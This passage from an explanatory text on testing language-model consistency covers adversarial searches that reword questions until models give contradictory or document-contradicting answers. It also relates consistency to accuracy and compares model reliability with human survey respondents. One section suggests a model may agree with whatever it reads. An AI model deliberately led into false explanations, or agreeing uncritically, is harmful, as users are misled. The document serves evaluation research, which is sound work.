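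In the other legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for ten altered versions of each, with better or worse criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The model had several chances to fail on each suspect, so the failure rate across all altered records could be as low as 0.5% (78 of 15,600).

### Searching through text

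Any legal arrangement of chess pieces will do for a test, but random edits to a sentence usually produce nonsense. In their 2018 work on NLI models, Minervini and Riedel therefore searched for sentences that broke a rule badly and were still plausible English. For the rule that contradiction works in both directions, their violation score is

max(0, P(s₁ contradicts s₂) − P(s₂ contradicts s₁)).

The score is near 1 when the model assigns a probability near 1 to a contradiction with the sentences in one order and near 0 with them in the other. If a rule has two premises, the lower of their probabilities replaces the first term. The search starts with ordinary sentences and changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence. It rejects edits that a language model scores as too improbable and looks for ones that raise the inconsistency score.

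In one example, the first sentence described a boy drinking from a fountain, and the second described a male getting a drink of water. Changing "male" to "man" in a third sentence raised the violation score from 0.00 to 0.94. The model now judged that the first sentence entailed the second. It also judged that the second entailed the third, wrongly treating every male as a man, but it did not judge that the first entailed the third.

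In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) worked backwards from the contradictions they wanted to find. They tested a model that classified the relation between two sentences and generated a written explanation of its decision. In one case the model generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside", and they searched for an input that would make it generate the opposite.

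1. Train a second model to work in reverse, taking the first sentence and an explanation and producing a second sentence that might lead to that explanation.
2. Write statements that contradict the original explanation, for instance by removing "not".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the reverse model to get a new second sentence.
4. Run the original model on the new pair, and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements.

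Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 pairs of inconsistent explanations, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers read the new inputs for 100 of these and judged 82% realistic, which implies about 443 realistic pairs. Given the sample size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 480. Three earlier manual scans had found no inconsistencies.

Even so, the search missed many inconsistencies of this kind. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, improved the second step by adding "not" as well as removing it, and by replacing words with their opposites from ConceptNet, the database behind BeliefBank's rules. They ran both the original search and the improved one on the same model.

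| | Original search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 days | 40 minutes |
| Contradictory statements tried | 24 million | 88,000 |
| Inconsistencies found | 384 | 1,494 |
| Test items with at least one | 2.19% | 12.88% |

The model was the same in both columns, so a success rate depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model.

### A second model as the searcher

Recent searches usually have a language model write the rewordings. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, used 347 multiple-choice questions that all the models under test had answered correctly. A wrong answer to an equivalent question therefore conflicted with an earlier one. Their method repeats four steps:

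1. A small, cheap model proposes several rewordings of the question.
2. The program measures how probable each rewording makes a chosen wrong answer.
3. If a rewording makes the wrong answer more probable than the best one so far, a stronger model checks that the meaning is unchanged.
4. The program keeps the best approved rewordings and uses them as the starting point for the next round.

With 30 tries per question, the search led Llama-3-3B to give at least one wrong answer with a false explanation on 80% of questions. Asking each original question 30 times did so on 48%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 37% and 10%. Without this comparison, readers might have credited the search with failures that repeating the original questions would also have found.

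*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applied this method and several others to newer models. Each model answered a question using a document in its prompt, and the search could change only the question. The table shows how often the method adapted from Liang and colleagues turned an answer that fitted the document into one that didn't.

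| Model | Finance documents | General topics | Documents that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |

A classifier labeled about 23% of these failures as abstentions rather than contradictions, because the model refused, hedged or said that it lacked information. Sharma and colleagues did not test larger reasoning models, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would perform.

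All these searches use separate questions. Tests such as the one in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) instead involve arguing with the model over several turns, so they measure its resistance to pressure.

### How a search can mislead

A search may find inputs that no user would write. Sharma and colleagues found that methods that replace individual words succeeded on at most 27% of questions on small open models, and often made the questions very unnatural. Rewordings from a second model were more natural and succeeded on 4% to 61% of questions, depending on the method, the model and the documents. The chess search also used positions without pawns, which are rare in master-level games, so the mistakes it found in Leela may not matter in play.

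One remedy is to give less weight to unnatural edits. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, used genetic search to choose combinations of edits, such as deleting letters and replacing words with synonyms. They multiplied each combination's success rate by the similarity between the original and edited texts. In their example, edits that succeed 68% of the time but leave the text barely recognizable (similarity 0.11) score 0.07, while milder edits with a success rate of 33% and a similarity of 0.87 score 0.29. However, the similarity is computed from embeddings, so it can stay high when a small edit reverses the meaning.

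Broken constraints are a bigger problem in a search than in a random sample, because a search selects the inputs that make answers differ. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 rewordings. Ten cause real conflicts, and another 100 change the meaning, so that a different answer is correct. The search will find 110 apparent conflicts, and 91% will be false. If a checker removes 90 of the 100 bad rewordings, half of the remaining apparent conflicts will still be false.

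The checkers in these studies were far from perfect. Liang and colleagues compared theirs with two people, who agreed with 77% and 68% of its approvals. If those rates held for the successful rewordings, the 80% success rate for Llama-3-3B would fall to between 54% and 62%, not much above the 48% from repeating the original questions. This is a rough estimate, since some questions may have had other, valid rewordings that also worked. Jang and colleagues read 3,000 of their detected inconsistencies and found false opposites, such as "man" and "people", which ConceptNet had supplied as opposites of "person".

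A search can also mistake random variation for an inconsistency. If a chatbot answers "yes" 99% of the time to every wording, a search that tries 200 wordings once each will get at least one "no" 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), although the wording has no effect. The tester should therefore ask both the original question and the new wording again, say 20 times each in separate conversations, and discard the answers that led to the find. If the chance of "no" is really 1%, three or more "no" answers in 20 will occur only about once in 1,000 retests. The fresh answers also give a fairer estimate of severity, because the search picked the wording partly for its unusually bad first result. Sharma and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, which removes most of this noise, but Rane's experiments with restarts showed that some remains.

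### Reporting a search

Suppose the museum draws 50 questions at random from its list, has a second model write 100 rewordings of each, and asks the chatbot each rewording once. For 30 questions, at least one answer conflicts with the answer to the original. After a person removes the rewordings that change the meaning or that no visitor would write, conflicts remain on 14 questions. In the retest, 12 rewordings of 9 questions still produce conflicts.

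| What to report | The museum's result |
|---|---|
| Budget | 5,000 rewordings with one answer each, plus the retests |
| Success rate | 9 of 50 questions (18%) |
| Hit rate | 12 of 5,000 rewordings (0.24%) |
| Finds lost to review and retesting | 21 of 30 questions |
| Baseline | The result of asking each original question 100 times |
| Severity | The change in the share of "yes" answers on fresh samples, and what a visitor might do as a result |

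Researchers should report the search budget alongside the success rate, because more tries find more failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that some unwanted replies appeared only after thousands of repeats of the same question, and that the number of repeats could change which of two models looked safer. The reported budget should include computing time or tokens, and researchers should also name the models that proposed and checked the rewordings. Comparing the results with those of a random search on the same budget shows whether the more sophisticated method was worth using.

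Researchers should measure severity at more than one threshold, because the threshold can change which search method looks better. In the chess experiment, the random search looked better for differences above 0.05 and the genetic search for differences above 0.5. Severity also depends on the consequences, so a conflict about whether a snake is venomous should take priority over one about where swallows nest, even if the chatbot's answers change less.

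To compare models, a tester should run the same search with the same budget on each, because reusing the failures found on one model is unfair to that model. Minervini and Riedel collected the 100 sentence pairs with the highest violation scores for each of several models and labeled each pair with its sentences in both orders. Two of the models were DAM and ESIM. DAM was 47% accurate and ESIM 72% on the pairs chosen for DAM, while DAM was 56% accurate and ESIM 52% on the pairs chosen for ESIM.

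A tester can estimate the ordinary rate of conflicts from a targeted sample by weighting each result, if the tester knows how much the sample favored certain questions. Suppose 2% of visitors' questions concern rare animals, but the museum draws 100 of its 200 test questions from that group. If 10 of those lead to conflicts and none of the other 100 do, the raw rate is 5%. Each rare-animal question counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a question, so the estimated rate for visitors is 10 × 0.04 / 200 = 0.2%. Angell and colleagues do the same with replies, sampling from an altered model that fails more often and weighting the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Weighting doesn't work for most searches because nobody knows how likely a visitor was to use the wording that the search found.

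If a search finds no inconsistencies, the museum can report only that this method found none with this budget. Manual scans by Camburu and colleagues found none in a model that had hundreds of inconsistencies.

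## Comparing consistency with accuracy

A search for contradictions can find only errors that conflict with a model's other answers. If the museum's chatbot gives every visitor the answer that swallows spend the winter asleep in mud, those answers are consistent but wrong. The museum therefore needs to know how many of the chatbot's errors are consistent, and whether its consistent answers are more likely to be right than its inconsistent ones.

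### How far the two can differ

Suppose a tester asks a set of yes/no questions in two equivalent wordings, and the model has accuracy a on each wording. The two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let w be the share of questions on which both are wrong. The first answer alone is wrong on 1 − a − w of the questions, and so is the second alone. Therefore

agreement = 1 − 2(1 − a − w) = 2a − 1 + 2w.

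If a is at least 0.5, w can range from 0 to 1 − a, so agreement can range from 2a − 1 to 1. The table shows the possibilities for a model that is right 90% of the time on each wording.

| How the errors fall | Both answers wrong | Agreement | Share of matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Independently | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| Half on the same questions | 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
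| Always on the same questions | 10% | 100% | 90% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. As its errors overlap more, agreement rises but becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, matching answers are no more accurate than answers in general.

An agreement rate of c limits accuracy to between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2. Agreement of 80% allows any accuracy from 10% to 90%, and agreement of 100% allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Perfect accuracy, however, guarantees perfect consistency on valid constraints.

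Accuracy places two bounds on consistency. If the model has accuracy a₁ on one wording and a₂ on the other, agreement can't exceed 1 − |a₁ − a₂|. And since every broken constraint contains at least one wrong answer, the violation rate can't exceed the sum of the error rates of the answers involved, so a very accurate model must look consistent. For example, if each answer in a three-question constraint is wrong 1% of the time, the model can break at most 3% of such constraints.

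### Consistent errors on finance questions

Zhang and colleagues measured how consistency and accuracy differ in practice. They drew 200 questions from each of four finance datasets. Three contain multiple-choice exam questions for financial analysts and market technicians, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables. One language model changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, and wrote three variants for each kind of change. A second model checked the variants. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the questions. Each observation combines the answer to an original question with the answers to its three variants of one kind.

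The consistency score is 1 − H/ln 4, where H is the entropy of the four answers. It is 1 if all four match and 0 if all four differ. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high consistency at 0.8, which divides the 23,170 observations into four quadrants. The last column is calculated from the number of observations in each quadrant.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
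| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency was informative, because the models were wrong almost six times as often when their answers varied. The high-consistency row still contained 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%), because it contained about 90% of all observations. If consistency had carried no information, about 90% of the errors would have been in that row.

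Whether the signal is good enough depends on its use. A reviewer who checked only the inconsistent tenth of the answers would find 40% of the errors, about four times as many as in a random tenth. But someone who discarded that tenth and trusted the rest would lower the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Two supporting results in the paper are weaker than they look. The first is that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical wrong answers in every variant. Each multiple-choice observation has four answers, and a three-to-one split scores 0.59, the highest score short of full agreement. A multiple-choice observation can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold only if all four answers match. The three multiple-choice datasets supplied 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, and exactly 942 consistent errors had identical answers, so the 77.7% is just the share of consistent errors that came from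 multiple-choice questions. The other 271 came from FinQA, where two numbers can presumably agree without being written identically.

The other result is that the share of consistent errors hardly changes with the threshold. It falls from 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.5 to 5.05% at 1.0, and is nearly flat from 0.6 upwards. For multiple-choice questions, it must be flat in that range because every threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 requires unanimity.

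The score also seems to mishandle negation. A model that picks option B for "Which fund carries the most risk?" should not pick B for "Which fund does not carry the most risk?" Zhang and colleagues state that a negated question needs a different answer, but their formula makes no exception for negation. They counted 42 negation observations as consistent errors, and 36 of these had the same answer throughout. Those 36 look like contradictions scored as agreement. Moving all 42 to the low-consistency row would lower the 60% only to 58%, so the main finding still holds. A model that correctly changed its answer may also have been scored as inconsistent, which would put some good answers in the wrong row.

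All 23,170 observations come from just 800 questions, so the 60% is less certain than the number of observations suggests.

Some consistent errors may come from the scoring rather than the model. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time will be marked wrong every time. Automatic scoring can cause a similar problem. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that about 30% of the consistent answers to hard questions that a text-matching program marked wrong were right. For example, the program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul".

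Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues calculated that independent errors would overlap on about 45 of the 4,264 items that both models answered. Both models were wrong on 282 items, and on 159 of those both were consistently wrong. Part of this overlap must occur because some questions are harder than others, but that doesn't help someone relying on agreement between models.

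### Consistency within one model

Mehta studied a different kind of consistency in agents that search a set of documents before answering. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs, and inconsistent if it used four or more. The last two columns show the results when the model answered only if three runs gave the same final answer.

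| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |

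For three of the models, waiting for three matching answers raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. It hardly helped Gemini, even though Gemini had the largest gap between consistent and inconsistent sequences of actions. So a tester can't assume that one kind of consistency will work because another does.

Difficulty explains much of the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions. When Mehta compared only easy questions, which most of the models got right, the gap ranged from 16.5 points for Gemini to zero for Claude. This matters for judging whether inconsistency is linked to error regardless of difficulty, but it matters less to the museum, which doesn't know in advance which questions are hard and can use inconsistency as a sign of difficulty.

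Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because many errors were the same in every run. These consistent errors made up 61% of errors for Claude, the more accurate model, and 25% for Llama. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense if random errors disappear first as models improve, leaving a larger share of consistent ones.

In some models, consistency carries no information about accuracy. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, gave five small models medical questions in five prompt styles, including plain language, formal language and an instruction to answer as a physician. On 77 of 200 licensing-exam questions (38.5%), Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer under all five prompts. Hariprasad's totals imply the following:

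| Gemma 2's answers | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same under all five prompts | 127 | 50 | 39% |
| Varied | 73 | 30 | 41% |

A clinic that trusted only the consistent answers would not have gotten more accurate ones. The version of Gemma 2 in this test is old and has only two billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current large models. It does show that testers have to check, for each model, whether consistent answers are more accurate.

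In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) deliberately lowered models' accuracy and measured the effect on consistency. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and a second version of each with an irrelevant passage added. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times at temperature zero. Consistency is 1 if the answer never changes over the five attempts, and each change subtracts 0.2.

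| | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Consistency without the passage | Consistency with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The passage reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth but barely changed average consistency across models. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switched between answers.

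These scores compare only repeats of an identical prompt, and a consistency test can reveal an error only if it varies something that affects the error. Comparing answers across the two versions would have revealed the damage without an answer key. Accuracy differed by about 12 points between the versions, so by the earlier bound at least about 12% of the paired answers must conflict.

### Consistency between models

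The most consistent model may not be the most accurate, even if a model's consistent answers are more likely to be correct than its inconsistent ones. Among the four instruction-tuned models in Hariprasad's study, Gemma 2 had the highest average consistency on all three sets of medical questions (0.85 to 0.89) and the lowest accuracy (33% to 44%). Llama 3.2 was less consistent (0.77 to 0.81) but answered 49% to 65% of questions correctly.

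*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Accuracy and consistency correlated at −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and at +0.79 among larger models.

The negative correlation may come from six small models that scored between 22% and 27% on all six benchmarks. With four options per question, a model would score in that range if it always chose the same option number. Such a model would be perfectly consistent but have accuracy near chance, which would lower the correlation. The correlation therefore probably doesn't mean that small models become less consistent as they improve. A tester should check that a model beats chance before interpreting its consistency.

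Part of the positive correlation between consistency and accuracy is automatic. A model with 95% accuracy on each of six wordings gets all six right on at least 70% of questions (1 − 6 × 0.05), whereas a model with 60% accuracy might never do so. Potash's link between incoherence and error was partly automatic for a similar reason. To learn whether consistency adds anything, a tester has to compare models or answers of similar accuracy.

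### Are more consistent models more prone to medical mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that greater consistency was associated with more mistakes. They tested whether ten models agreed with their own earlier output, using 12 tests and questions about 491 concepts. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to answer it. In another, it writes a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then judges whether the reasoning is incomplete.

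The researchers compared these scores, corrected for chance, with how often models reproduced medical mistakes from a collection confirmed by physicians. They calculated this rate for each model and medical concept, then estimated how it varied with consistency after allowing for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. The coefficient for consistency was 1.116, so a model scoring 0.1 higher on consistency had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

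The analysis has 440 rows, one for each pair of a model and a concept, but the association between consistency and accuracy comes almost entirely from differences between the ten models. Mancoridis and Hitzig show this by estimating the association in three ways.

| Method | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for similarity between rows on the same concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | Below 0.000001 |
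| Also allowing for similarity between rows from the same model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

The first row treats each model's results on different concepts as separate evidence about consistency, which exaggerates the certainty. The second row is fairer, but its p-value relies on an approximation that works best with many models. A more cautious calculation for ten models (a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.07. In the third row, the association nearly disappears, and models did not clearly make more mistakes on the concepts where they were more consistent.

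Ten models are too few to establish how closely consistency and accuracy are related. With ten independent models, a simple correlation must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even an observed correlation of 0.65 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.03 to 0.91. These models also aren't fully independent, since four came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google, and they can differ in many ways that affect both scores.

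A tendency to say yes is one such difference. In each of the four tests in which a model judged its own reasoning, "yes" counted as the consistent reply. A model that agrees with whatever it reads would score well on these tests, and it might also accept a flawed assumption in a medical question. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency. They also found that leaving out the test with incomplete reasoning substantially weakened the association.

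The study therefore gives good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone. It is much weaker evidence that more consistent models are generally more dangerous, and it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause mistakes.

### Separating the two

When a new method makes a model both more accurate and more consistent, the gain in consistency may simply follow from the gain in accuracy. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with factual questions in up to 13 languages. Their methods had a model work out its answer in another language, or in several, before replying in the language of the question. They sorted pairs of replies about the same fact by whether both, one or neither was right.

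Let P₀(consistent | s) be the share of pairs in group s that were consistent under the old method, and P₁(s) the share of all pairs that fall in group s under the new one. If consistency rose only because accuracy did, the new method's consistency should be

expected consistency = Σ P₀(consistent | s) × P₁(s).

An example with invented figures shows the calculation.

| Replies | Share of pairs, old method | Consistent, old method | Share of pairs, new method | Expected contribution |
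|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| One right | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Neither right | 30% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 62% | 100% | 68% |

If the new method's replies are 72% consistent, accuracy accounts for 6 of the 10 points of improvement, leaving 4 that it doesn't explain. In the actual study, consistency exceeded the expected figure by 4.3 points when the model chose the language and by 6 points when the researchers combined answers from a fixed set of languages.

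Diskind and colleagues supported this with two standard tests. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the methods within each of the three groups and pools the results. A logistic regression estimates the effect of the method on the odds of consistency while holding the group fixed. Both gave p-values below 0.001. One fact can produce dozens of language pairs, so these p-values are probably too small if the tests treated pairs as independent.

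The extra consistency is not necessarily an improvement. If a question has one right answer, two right replies always agree and a right reply never agrees with a wrong one, so consistency can vary only when both replies are wrong. Apart from errors by the model judge, any gain in consistency that accuracy doesn't explain means the model repeats the same wrong answer more often. Users get more consistent answers, but a consistency test will detect fewer of the errors.

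Another way to separate consistency from accuracy is to use questions that the model can't get wrong. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, and tested whether a model's belief changed as the text in its context grew longer. A model can't score better on such a test merely by knowing more answers.

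One study found that size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training also increased the number of logical failures.

This design requires the model to have a reason to keep its choice. If a question asks for an example of a bird and the options are a swallow, a robin and an owl, a model that chooses the swallow once and the robin later has not contradicted itself. It would have a reason to stay with the swallow if, for example, it had already written an argument that leads to "swallow" and then had to state its conclusion.

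### When consistency can stand in for accuracy

Agreement between a model's answers is good evidence that they are correct when its errors are independent. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If its errors on two wordings of a yes/no question are independent, matching answers are right 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, matching answers are right 87% of the time, because two wrong answers rarely match. If the model always repeats its errors, matching answers are right 60% of the time in both cases.

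This suggests that consistency should work best on questions with many possible answers, but the finance study's results are a reason not to rely on that. Consistent errors made up 48% of all errors on the easier analyst exam and 83% on FinQA, where the answer could be any number. A plausible reason is that a model using the wrong method for a calculation will get the same wrong number each time.

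Testers should also vary the questions in ways that disrupt likely causes of error. For example, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question exposes a preference for one letter, which repeating the same prompt doesn't do. Testers should be especially cautious about treating consistency as evidence of accuracy if developers have trained or repaired the model to be consistent. REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality*, made answers much more consistent but hardly more accurate, so their consistency became weaker evidence that they were true.

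Despite these limits, consistency may be the best signal available when the correct answers are unknown. Mehta compared it with models' ratings of their own confidence, measuring how often each signal made a randomly chosen failure look more doubtful than a randomly chosen success. A useless signal would do this 50% of the time. Consistency did it 65% to 74% of the time, and stated confidence 48% to 55%.

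A small labeled sample can show whether consistency works for a particular purpose:

1. Ask every question in several wordings, and divide the questions into those with consistent and inconsistent answers.
2. Draw a random sample from each group. Take more from the consistent group, because it is usually larger and its errors are rarer.
3. Have people mark each answer as right or wrong without knowing which group it came from. They should check the answer key whenever it conflicts with a consistent answer.
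4. Calculate the error rate in each group and multiply it by the size of the group.
5. Repeat the check for each subject and question format that matters, and whenever the model changes.

Suppose the museum asks 1,000 questions in four wordings each, and the staff label 250 of them.

| Answers | Questions | Labeled | Wrong | Error rate (95% interval) | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
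| Consistent | 900 | 200 | 12 | 6% (3.5–10%) | 54 |
| Inconsistent | 100 | 50 | 17 | 34% (22–48%) | 34 |

The intervals don't overlap, so consistency is informative for this chatbot. An estimated 61% of the errors are in the consistent group, though with so few labels the true share could be from about 45% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing this share with the error rate among consistent answers.

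The staff should first check the 100 questions the chatbot answered inconsistently, because that would find about 34 errors, compared with about 9 in a random 100. Asking the chatbot the same questions again would find few of the other 54 or so errors, so the staff would have to compare its answers with a field guide or ask a curator.

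## Comparing models with human respondents

In the last example, the museum's chatbot gave inconsistent answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. The museum's guides might do no better, because people misread questions, guess, forget what they said last time and change their minds. A tester needs to know how consistently people answer the same questions before calling a model unusually consistent or inconsistent. Survey researchers have studied the consistency of people's answers for more than 60 years.

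### What unstable answers mean

Panel surveys question the same people more than once, and many of the answers change. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse took this as a sign that many people had no real attitude on the issues they were asked about. He also argued that people's opinions on different issues fit together only loosely, except among the politically engaged.

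Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability was measurement error. A person with a settled view may still misread a question or hesitate between two points on a scale. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder also blamed measurement error in *The Strength of Issues* (2008).

Interviewing people twice can't settle whether those who change their answers lack fixed views or sometimes misreport them. Suppose 20% of people change their answer to a yes/no question. It could be that 60% have fixed views and the other 40% answer at random each time, so half of that 40% change. It could also be that everyone has a fixed view, but each answer has an 11.3% chance of not matching it (2 × 0.113 × 0.887 = 0.20). The table shows how many people would give the same answer every time under each explanation.

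| Times asked | If 40% have no view | If everyone has a view but answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | 30% |

A tester can ask a model the same question ten times and get ten fresh answers, which isn't possible with a person. The results then describe differences between questions rather than between people. If a model always repeats its answer on 60% of questions and splits evenly on the rest, it has no settled answer to the other 40%. If it instead departs from its usual answer about one time in nine on every question, it has settled answers but gives them with some random error.

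Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that among human respondents, weaker partisans repeated their answers as reliably as stronger ones. This modestly supports Achen's side, because weaker partisans would probably have been less reliable if unstable answers came mainly from people without political views. However, party loyalty is only a rough guide to who has political views.

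Researchers now disagree about models in much the same way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the measurement side in its title. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave each model a survey of worldviews ten times and found stable differences between models. On average, two runs of the same model gave different answers on 13% of the survey's 42 dimensions, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The same-model rate ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

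Stable answers don't prove that the measurement side is wrong, because a fixed habit, such as always picking the last option, is stable too.

### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

Classical test theory, a standard account of measurement error, treats each recorded answer as a stable part plus an error that differs each time. Test-retest reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from the stable part. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates it from repeated answers:

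ICC = (variance between respondents) / (variance between respondents + variance within respondents).

If the variance between people is 0.9 and the variance in one person's repeated answers is 0.6, the ICC is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. An ICC of 1 means every respondent repeats their answers exactly. At 0, two answers from one person are no more alike than answers from two different people.

The ICC depends on both how much respondents differ from one another and how consistently each one answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the profiles of 1,000 people from the European Social Survey. The model answered 15 questions in the role of each person, three times in separate calls.

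| Question | Identical answers in two calls | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 92.1% | 0.645 |
| Life satisfaction | 72.5% | 0.926 |
| Whether people try to be helpful | 54.4% | 0.846 |

The question with the most identical answers has the lowest ICC. In the main part of the study, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 88.6% of profiles. The simulated people hardly differed, so a few changed answers accounted for much of the variance. As with kappa, a tester should report raw agreement alongside the ICC.

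### How noise weakens a correlation

Noise also makes related answers look less related than they are. If two items have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ × ρ₂).

Noise in survey answers lowers the observed correlation between items, an effect survey researchers call attenuation. A true correlation of 0.8 between two items, each with a reliability of 0.6, appears as 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.48. If a set of simulated respondents has the same true correlation but a reliability of 0.95 on each item, the observed correlation is 0.76. Someone comparing 0.76 with 0.48 would conclude that the simulated opinions fit together much better than people's, when the only difference is noise. Dividing each figure by √(ρ₁ × ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two items, gives 0.8 in both cases. The correction needs good estimates of reliability, because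 an estimate that is too low can push the corrected correlation above 1.

Bang and colleagues had three models answer American surveys as people with given demographic and party profiles. The simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those in the human samples. Attenuation, the weakening of correlations by noise in the answers, could explain some of this difference. If the simulated answers had no noise and the true correlations were equal, the ratio would be 1 divided by the human reliability. A ratio of 1.6 would then require a human reliability of about 0.63, which is plausible for single survey questions. A ratio of 4.6 would require about 0.22, so noise in the human answers is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

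Suchecki and Florès made a similar check. The profiles predicted 19% of the variance in real people's answers and 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's, or 88% after correcting for the model's noise. For noise alone to explain the gap, human reliability on a typical question would have to be as low as 0.22, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers was error. A likelier explanation is that people with the same profile differ and the model leaves out most of those differences, so a simulated person can be too consistent.

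### How reliable simulated respondents are

The largest reliability comparison is in *Plausible but Not Valid* by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), who had 37 models fill in a 68-item Lithuanian questionnaire about work, using the profiles of real employees. They repeated the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 profiles with 31 of the models. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. It matched or exceeded a human reference of 0.78 in 23 of the 31 models.

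Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a real respondent who retakes the survey. This comparison is approximate, because the human figure of 0.78 is pooled from published research and does not come from retesting the same employees.

The ICCs also describe scores averaged over several items, and averaging cancels noise. If a scale has k equivalent items, each with reliability ρ, the reliability of the average is

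kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

A six-item scale has a reliability of 0.78 when each item has a reliability of only 0.37. A model can therefore look reliable on whole scales while often changing its answers to individual items.

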